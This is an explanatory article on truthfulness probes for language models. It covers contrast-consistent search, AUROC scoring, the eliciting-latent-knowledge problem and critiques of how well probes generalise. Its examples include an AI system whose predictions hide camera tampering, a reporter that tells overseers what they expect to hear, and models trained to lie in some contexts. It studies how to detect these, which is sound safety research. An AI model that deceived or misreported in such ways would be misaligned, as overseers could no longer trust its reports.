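# Do truthfulness probes trained on contrast pairs generalise beyond their training data?

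## What a truthfulness probe is and what it would have to do

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a score for whether a piece of text is true. Researchers train it on texts they already know to be true or false, then apply it to others. Many probes learn from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the final answer. These probes usually do well on new examples that resemble their training data. Researchers disagree about how accurate they remain on other texts, and most of a probe's practical value depends on that.

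### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", it turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer updates each list using information from earlier tokens. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Most probing studies take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result. Many take them at the last token, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text.

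A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) after "Are cats mammals? Yes" and (0.5, 4.0, 0.5) after "Are cats mammals? No". A probe with weights (1, −0.5, 0) gives the first text a score of 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.0 and the second 0.5 − 2.0 + 0 = −1.5. The score is the inner product *s* = *w* · *x*, where *x* is the activation and *w* is the list of weights. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability, here 0.88 and 0.18. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true texts lie further along it than false ones.

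More elaborate classifiers can score higher than linear probes. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a small neural network beat every linear probe from the tenth layer onwards at distinguishing a model's right answers to trivia questions from its wrong ones. But *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself and so reveal little about what the activations contained. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

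The two texts about cats form a contrast pair. They share a question and a topic and are nearly the same length, so subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes most of what they have in common. The texts still differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. A single pair cannot separate these two differences, so a training set also needs questions such as "Are cats reptiles?", where the true answer is "No". Only some fitting methods use labels that mark which text in each pair is true.

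### How to grade a ranking

Most studies evaluate probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the probe gives a random true example a higher score than a random false one. Here are five texts with invented scores.

| Text | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | 2.0 |
| Is seven an even number? Yes | false | 1.3 |
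| Is Paris in France? Yes | true | 0.9 |
| Is iron a gas? No | true | 0.4 |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | −1.5 |

Three true texts and two false ones make six pairs of one true and one false text. The probe scores the true text higher in four pairs and the false claim about seven higher in the other two. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks the texts at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

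An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false text above every true one. Such a probe still separates the two perfectly, because reversing the sign of all its weights gives an AUROC of 1. In general, this reversal changes an AUROC of *a* to 1 − *a*. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) emphasises this point, since a probe far below 0.5 is clearly responding to something connected with truth, although what that is remains an open question.

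AUROC also doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so adding 10 to every score in the table wouldn't change it. But using a probe as an alarm requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits one kind of text may be wrong for another. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted on bare statements still usually ranked true statements above false ones in chat-formatted text, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models, but the overall level of the scores had shifted.

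### Why anyone wants one

People build truthfulness probes mainly because they worry that a model's words may be a poor guide to the information inside it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and gave its standard example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and humans approve the predictions that look good. Some series of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must account for the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation, but people watching the video can't see that information.

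One might train an extra component, a "reporter", to answer questions about the vault, using simple cases in which humans are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal picture of the vault into plain answers. The other works out what a human would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the humans are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers in training, so the data do not favour the honest one. If the humans are sometimes wrong, the data favour the reporter that copies their mistakes.

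Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. Probes are attractive partly because they use a model's internal activations, not just its behaviour, but their training labels can still be ambiguous. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give true answers in one context and false ones in another. They note that a probe fitted only in the truthful context could be detecting either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the training labels fit both.

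Collin Burns, who helped invent the first of these methods to use contrast pairs, gave two reasons for optimism in a post about the paper that introduced it, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. First, a passage full of true statements will probably continue with more of them, so tracking truth can help a model predict text. Second, truth obeys logic, so if a claim is true, its negation is false. Few other features of a text have this property, so it can help a search single out truth. Burns also acknowledged that existing models may contain only something like "what a human would say is true", and that the original work offered no way to distinguish this from what the model itself treats as true.

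Mallen and colleagues observe that a truthfulness probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human checker, as long as it makes mistakes on different questions. The harder requirement is that the probe keep working where nobody can check it.

### Statements, answers and lies

Papers on "truth" in language models aim at three different targets, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

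The simplest target for a probe is the truth of a statement that the model reads. A researcher gives the model a statement such as "Cats are mammals" and labels it true or false according to the facts. The model doesn't need to generate any text. Poulis and colleagues study this case and distinguish it from work on the model's own output.

Other work uses probes to detect whether a model's own answer is correct, so the false examples are the model's mistakes. The model very likely contains the fact that makes "Cats are reptiles" false, but when it gets an obscure trivia question wrong, it may not contain a better answer. A probe that detects such an error may be responding to signs that the model is uncertain. However, *Not One Belief* reports a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

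*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that a probe trained on correctness labels can still end up following the model's own judgement. Lu had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions several times, kept one right and one wrong answer per question, and asked each model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu then built a probe on one subject by subtracting the mean activation of incorrect answers from that of correct ones, without using the model's opinions, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight such tests, the probe ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu deliberately selected cases where the model was confidently mistaken about whether an answer was correct, so the result is weak evidence of how often a correctness probe would go wrong in ordinary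 use.

The third target is lying. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines a false answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. For labelling, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie when the prompt tells the model to deceive and the model gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Under this rule, a confused model that tries to deceive but accidentally states the truth is not lying, although it would be under the older definition of a lie as stating what one believes to be false.

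Role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie. A model asked to speak as a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a lie, because it contradicts what the same model says consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper defends this choice on safety grounds, since the user receives the same falsehood either way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more narrowly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may say many things it "knows" to be false, but on this view it is probably acting on reflex rather than deceiving strategically.

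A probe for one of these targets can therefore be useless for another. If a model has wrongly learnt that whales are fish and says so, a correctness probe should flag the reply, but a lie detector should not. A truth probe that accurately reflects what the model has learnt should score the reply as true. If a user writes "Cats are reptiles, aren't they?" and the model corrects the mistake, a truth probe run over the whole conversation will mark the user's sentence as false, although the model has neither erred nor lied.

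### Leaving the training data behind

Test data are out-of-distribution when they differ from a probe's training data, but the term is not very informative unless one says how they differ. Five kinds of change cover most tests of truthfulness probes. In the table below, the examples for wording and difficulty come from Poulis and colleagues, and the examples for kind of truth and model behaviour come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026).

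| What changes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | which country a city is in | whether cats are mammals |
| Wording | "The city of Paris is in France." | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Difficulty | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |
| Kind of truth | "A triangle has three sides" | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Model behaviour | the model keeps to its own answer | the model switches to the answer a user says they prefer |

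Rewording a statement is perhaps the fairest test of a probe, since a paraphrase doesn't change whether the statement is true. The research group EleutherAI tried to fit probes that treat paraphrases alike, reasoning that a logically consistent person would give roughly the same credence to all statements with a similar meaning.

Changes in question difficulty and model behaviour matter most for the problem of latent knowledge. People can label only the questions they can answer, so a probe meant for harder questions has to generalise from easier ones. People also cannot grade a probe on questions that no one can answer. Mallen and colleagues get round this by treating the easiest quarter of a dataset as the questions people could label and the hardest quarter as the ones they could not, while keeping the true answers to both. In their most demanding test, which changes both difficulty and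 behaviour, they train the probe on easy questions that the model answers truthfully and test it on hard questions that the model answers falsely.

The usual check in machine learning is much less demanding. A researcher sets aside some of the examples, fits the probe on the rest, and measures its accuracy on the held-out examples. This is useful because an activation contains thousands of numbers, so many directions separate a few hundred training examples by chance, and most of those fail on new examples. But the check cannot detect a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. If every true statement in a collection is also the more familiar-sounding one, the same will hold for the held-out examples, and a probe for familiarity will get a perfect score. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call for tests on out-of-distribution data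 for this reason. They add that even a genuine correlation does not show that the model uses the feature.

Jayabahu gives an unusually clear demonstration that accuracy on held-out data may not show what a probe tracks. In a small game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe fitted on those trials might be tracking either one, and testing it on held-out ally trials can't show which. Two probes, each fitted on ally trials under a different system prompt, both reached 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials from one version of the game. On that version's rival trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and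 the other had 0.080. The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the bit outright, a probe may be detecting only a retained copy of it, but the standard held-out test still missed the difference between the two probes.

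## How contrast-pair probes are fitted, and the first results

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to fit a truthfulness probe without labels for which texts are true. Researchers can therefore fit a probe on questions that people can't answer. Within a few months, other researchers had shown that simpler methods do nearly as well on the same pairs, and that even untrained probes beat chance under the paper's scoring rule.

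### Building and normalising the pairs

Below, *x*⁺ is the text ending in "Yes" and *x*⁻ is the one ending in "No". The pairs can come from any question with two mutually exclusive answers. For a film review, both texts ask whether the review is positive or negative, and one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". For a news article with four possible topics, Burns and colleagues offer the right topic and a random wrong one, in random order. Building these pairs requires knowing the right topic, but the fitting procedure is not given that information.

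The researchers then run the model on each text separately and save the activation at the last token, by default from the last layer. The final word affects the activation in much the same way for every question, and this effect can easily be larger than the effect of whether the text is true. Without a correction, a probe could learn to tell "Yes" from "No".

The correction subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts with their own mean. Suppose one number in the activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the model adds 1 to it if the text is true and subtracts 1 if it is false.

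| Text | Before | Group mean | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes (false) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? No (true) | −4 | −5 | 1 |

After normalisation, the sign of this number depends only on whether the text is true, whereas before it depended only on the final word. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they found this less important.

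The example works because the effects of the final word and of truth add together. An early critique, *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, describes a feature for which subtracting the mean doesn't remove the effect of the final word. Suppose the feature is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", except that 10% of the time the sign is wrong. The mean of the "Yes" group is then 0.8, and subtracting it leaves 0.2 for nine texts in ten and −1.8 for the tenth. The "No" group has the same values with opposite signs. The sign of the normalised feature still identifies the final word 90% of the time, so a probe could still learn the word. Burns replied by email that, empirically, the method seemed to work and didn't seem to find odd features like this one.

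### The CCS loss

A CCS probe is a linear probe with weights *w* on the normalised activations, plus a constant *b* that it adds to the score before turning it into a probability *p*. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that give the lowest average value of this loss over all the pairs:

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency. It grows as the probability that "Yes" is right and the probability that "No" is right move away from adding up to 1, so if the first is 0.9, the second should be 0.1. The second term penalises low confidence and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

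If a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is their sum, 0.05. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, but its confidence term would raise the loss to 0.25. A probe that gave every text 0 would have a confidence term of zero, but its consistency term would raise the loss to 1. The loss is zero only when one text in the pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

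Burns and colleagues start from random weights and adjust them in small steps that reduce the loss. They repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. The loss uses no truth labels. The method relies on negation to single out truth, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition.

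### Scoring a question and choosing the sign

To answer a new question, the researchers again write out both versions. The probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and the researchers average them. In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this rule can be simplified. The average is above 0.5 exactly when *p*(*x*⁺) is larger than *p*(*x*⁻), which happens exactly when *w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻) is above zero, where *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ now stand for the normalised activations. The constant *b* cancels out. A CCS probe used in this way only compares two versions of the same question, and its score for either version alone may mean little. EleutherAI found that taking this difference is often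 necessary for good performance. This makes it harder to use the probe to monitor a model's ordinary writing, where sentences don't come paired with their negations.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They fitted probes to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, even though the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

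The loss does not depend on which answers are true. If the probe had assigned 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would still be 0.05, but the averaged prediction would be 0.15. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without identifying which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues chose between the two labellings by scoring each test set both ways and keeping the higher accuracy, which requires the test labels.

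They also described a way to identify the true group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The group the probe assigns this combined claim to is the false one, provided that the model can evaluate such combinations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. Other researchers still use labels. EleutherAI chooses the sign that does best on labelled examples, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two accuracies, as the original paper did.

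Choosing the better sign adds little accuracy if a probe's answers are random. Random answers to 400 test questions would average about 52% accuracy under this rule. The rule helps a systematically wrong probe much more, raising an accuracy of 30% to 70%. The original experiments also used labels to choose the training data. Angsten and Hays (2023) observe in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that every training set had equal numbers of questions with each answer, which required knowing the answers.

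### Other probes from the same pairs

There are several other ways to find a direction from the pairs. The top-component method subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation for each question, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. A positive projection onto this direction counts as one answer and a negative projection as the other.

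It isn't obvious why the direction of greatest variation should have anything to do with truth. An argument by Nora Belrose of EleutherAI makes the connection. Pick any direction, and let *A* be the score of a "Yes" text along it and *B* the score of the matching "No" text. After normalisation both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = E[*A*²] + E[*B*²] − 2E[*AB*]

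where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last adds to the total when *A* and *B* have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. In the cat example, *A* = 1 and *B* = −1 give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A feature that depends only on a question's topic gives both texts the same score, for example 1 and 1, and contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The top-component method thus rewards roughly the same things as CCS, without an explicit rule about probabilities.

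If labels are available, researchers can use them to fit the probe directly. Burns and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the two normalised activations of each pair, joined end to end, and treated its accuracy as a ceiling for the unsupervised methods. Lu built correctness probes using difference in means, a simpler method that needs only the average activation of each group.

| Method | What it finds | Labels needed to fit | How the sign is settled |
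|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | opposite and confident probabilities | no | labels, or combined statements |
| Top component | the direction in which pair differences vary most | no | labels, or combined statements |
| Logistic regression on pairs | the weights that best predict the labels | yes | during fitting |
| Difference in means | the direction from the average false text to the average true one | yes | during fitting |

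### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process a whole text at once and are suited to classification. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, as modern chatbots do. The researchers used ten datasets covering sentiment, news and encyclopaedia topics, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted probes on 60% of them and tested on the rest, using about nine wordings of each task.

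Burns and colleagues mainly compared their method with zero-shot prompting, which poses the question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. Some models favour one answer regardless of the question, so they adjusted the threshold until half the predictions went each way. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent. They left T0 out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

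| Model | Zero-shot, adjusted | CCS | Top component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own zero-shot answers by 4 percentage points on average, but T5 accounts for more than half of that lead. Without T5, the average lead falls to about 1.9 points. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. The gap between CCS and logistic regression was three times as large as CCS's lead over zero-shot answers.

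*My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* adds that better prompts might have raised the zero-shot score, and that an error rate of 29% is far too high for questions about safety. The post also notes that the experiments measured agreement with the facts, which is the same as agreement with the model's knowledge only if the model knows the facts. Researchers still dispute whether activations hold more than the model's answers reveal, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "Mostly Not".

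Burns and colleagues tested more directly whether CCS merely repeats a model's output. They put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on its encoder activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models that the prefix seriously misled. CCS accuracy on activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, which is closer to the output, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Correct answers in the prefix also had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the prefix may have distracted the model more than it encouraged falsehood.

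A separate experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, before the review. This training does not make the model's output at the final token a useful guide to the answer. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the best method they could construct for reading the answer from the output. At least for sentiment, the activations held information that was hard to get from the output.

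To measure generalisation, Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other. Most of the probes did about as well as ones fitted on the test task itself. Probes fitted on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes tested on the task they were fitted on. They concluded that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

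Two details of the method make this transfer easier. The researchers normalised each dataset separately, so a probe tested on a new task used that task's own group means. They also scored the probe with whichever sign gave the better result on each test set, so a probe that ranked every wrong answer in the new task above the right one would get a perfect score. The results therefore support the claim that a direction found on one task separates right from wrong answers on another, but they don't show whether the same end of that direction corresponds to "true" in both tasks.

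### How much of the work the pairs do

The CCS paper presents CCS as a method that finds truth through its logical consistency. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued that the pairs account for most of its performance. An early version of the CCS paper reported an average accuracy of 69.2% for the top-component method and 69.8% for a related method that looks for a direction in which the pair differences form two tight clusters. Emmons calculated that these are 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. The current version of the CCS paper reports slightly higher figures, 70.1% and 70.2%.

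These percentages slightly overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because random guessing would also reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the top-component method achieves about 95% of CCS's gain with the current figures, so the conclusion hardly changes. Emmons suggested that the remaining gap might come from the constant *b*, which the simpler methods lack. However, Fry and colleagues showed that *b* cancels out of the prediction, so it could help only by leading the fit to a better direction.

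Fry and colleagues found that the top-component method did slightly better than CCS, averaging 73% against 71% over five datasets and four sets of activations. They too concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, and between 81% and 100%, close to the full method, with only the confidence term. They explain this by showing that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made pairs truth is often one of those directions. So consistency, the logical property that motivated CCS, contributes much less to its accuracy than the confidence term does.

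The same paper shows that the top-component method isn't always a safe replacement for CCS. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the answer word, the two methods had nearly identical accuracy on comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews. One token later, at the full stop, the top-component method fell to 51–56% on these datasets, while CCS stayed above 90%. The useful direction was still present, but it was only the second or fourth largest source of variation.

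### Random probes and redundant directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe fitted on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each. This result favours the original claim because it makes it less likely that CCS was finding an unrelated feature in every dataset.

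Roger then measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. A random direction usually overlaps a little with any feature that strongly affects the activations, and choosing the better sign turns an overlap in either direction into an accuracy above 50%. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with chance. Burns agreed, but noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

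Using random probes instead of chance as the baseline matters more where CCS is weaker. Random probes averaged 64% in Fry and colleagues' experiments, so CCS's 71% was only 7 points above them, though it was 21 points above chance. Random probes have since become a standard baseline, for example in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by fitting a series of probes, each with a direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones, meaning that the inner product of their weights was zero. Accuracy on UnifiedQA was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over 20 rounds of fitting. Roger took this to mean that there are many "truth-like" directions and that it may be hard to pick out the one that matches what the model believes.

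Burns disagreed with that interpretation, and a toy example Roger gave in the same discussion helps show why. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal and each is perfectly accurate, but the two groups differ along only one direction, the difference in means (2, 2, 2). Removing that direction makes the groups indistinguishable. Roger found the same pattern in real activations, where removing the difference in means reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature.

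The toy example also shows why redundancy is a problem for generalisation. All three probes classify the training data identically, but if a new kind of text had the activation (1, −1, −1), the first would classify it as true and the other two as false. The training data give no reason to prefer any of them. Burns's argument makes it plausible that the 20 directions are interchangeable on familiar data, but only tests on different data can show whether they are interchangeable there too.

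Roger's last finding about the loss is that CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on test questions than a constant answer would, which is harder to reconcile with the original account. The best constant answer gives every text a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.2. A probe might instead give "Yes" 0.95 and "No" 0.85, which should sum to 1, for a loss of 1.36. Averaging 0.95 with 1 − 0.85 gives 0.55, so the probe still answers "Yes" and may well be right. High accuracy on new questions is therefore no evidence that the probe gives consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation on those questions. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that because CCS needs no labels, researchers can include the hard questions in the training data and so depend less on generalisation.

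### Weaker results on GPT-style models

GPT-J had the lowest CCS accuracy of the five models in the original averages. When Fry and colleagues tested CCS on the similar GPT-Neo, it reached only 55%, compared with 56% for random probes. Supervised probes reached 76%, so the activations contained information that CCS missed.

Roger found that CCS on GPT-J also depended heavily on how the text ended. Adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, while logistic regression was unaffected. Reading the activations eight layers earlier largely avoided the problem. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layers of such a model keep mainly what it needs to predict the next token. This may include whether the answer was right if the text ends there, but not if another phrase follows.

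Schouten and Bloem's results on Llama-2-7b, another model that predicts one token at a time, fit this advice. They read activations from layer 16, about halfway through the model. CCS reached 99% accuracy on statements about cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, but on some other datasets accuracy varied with the random starting weights. For one set of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, accuracy using activations from the answer word ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs.

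They traced one persistent failure, on a set of cause-and-effect questions called COPA, to the contrast pairs. One question is whether someone who saw a man cut into a queue is more likely to have confronted him or smiled at him. The labels record which answer is more plausible, but the two answers often differ in emotional tone too. The most consistent direction in the activations separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and CCS typically did little better than chance. The second most consistent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

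## Mathematical arguments about what training pairs can and cannot fix

On the COPA questions, CCS could learn emotional tone instead of truth. If one answer is pleasant and the other unpleasant, a probe for pleasantness gives the two texts opposite and confident scores, as a probe for truth would, so it also has a low CCS loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves more generally that, for any way of sorting questions into two groups, there is a probe that reproduces the sorting and has a CCS loss of zero.

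### A zero-loss probe for any feature

Let *h*(*q*) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question *q*. Define a probe that gives the text ending in "Yes" the probability *h*(*q*) and the text ending in "No" the probability 1 − *h*(*q*). The consistency term of the loss is then

[*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

The confidence term is the square of the smaller of *h*(*q*) and 1 − *h*(*q*). One of these is always 0, so this term is also 0. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). Both equal *h*(*q*), so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the rule assigns 1.

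Suppose the rule assigns 1 to questions about cats and 0 to all others.

| Question | True answer | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (right) |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (wrong) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No (wrong) |
| Is iron a gas? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No (right) |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, and it would still get two right with its sign reversed. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for four questions. All 16 have a loss of zero, including the one that gets every question right and the one that gets every question wrong. A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but its outputs can get arbitrarily close if its scores are large enough in magnitude.

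The paper's other theorem extends the problem to probes with an imperfect loss. The probe in the earlier example gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, so it answers "Yes". Replacing each probability with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "No". The sum of the two probabilities changes from 1.1 to 0.9, but it still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term is still 0.01.

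The original confidence term does change, from 0.2² to 0.1², because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The paper considers this asymmetry unmotivated and replaces the term with a symmetrised one, the square of the smallest of *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). Both versions of the probe then have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Making the same swap on every question where a probe disagrees with some arbitrary rule turns the probe into a classifier for that rule without changing its loss. A low loss alone is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth.

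### Whether a linear probe could find one

Both theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. They do not show that a CCS probe, which computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can represent one of these functions, or that fitting would find the right weights.

Under the cat rule, the zero-loss probe favours "Yes" on questions about cats and "No" on all others. It therefore has to follow the product *c* · *v*, where *c* is 1 for a question about cats and −1 otherwise, and *v* is 1 for a text ending in "Yes" and −1 for one ending in "No". A probe that only detected cat questions would give both texts in a pair about cats a probability of 1, so its consistency term would be 1 rather than 0.

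A weighted sum of *c* and *v* plus a constant can't match the sign of their product, a kind of combination computer scientists call an exclusive or (XOR). The sum would have to be positive when *c* and *v* are both 1 and when they are both −1. Those two scores add up to twice the constant, so the constant would have to be positive. The scores in the two mixed cases would have to be negative, but they also add up to twice the constant, so the constant would have to be negative too, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore follow the product only if the model's activations already contain it in some form.

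Truth is also a product involving the final word. Let *c* represent the question's topic, let *v* be 1 when the text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", and let *r* be 1 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". A text is true when its final word matches the right answer, so truth is *r* · *v*. Suppose an activation contains the four numbers *c*, *v*, *c* · *v* and *r* · *v*. Normalising the pairs removes *v*, and subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation removes *c*. This leaves differences of 2*c* in the third number and 2*r* in the fourth. Contrast pairs therefore cancel the topic but keep both its product with the final word and truth, because both change sign when the final word changes. The discussion below a post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gives essentially this explanation, and adds that it isn't clear how further normalisation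 could remove the unwanted product without also removing truth.

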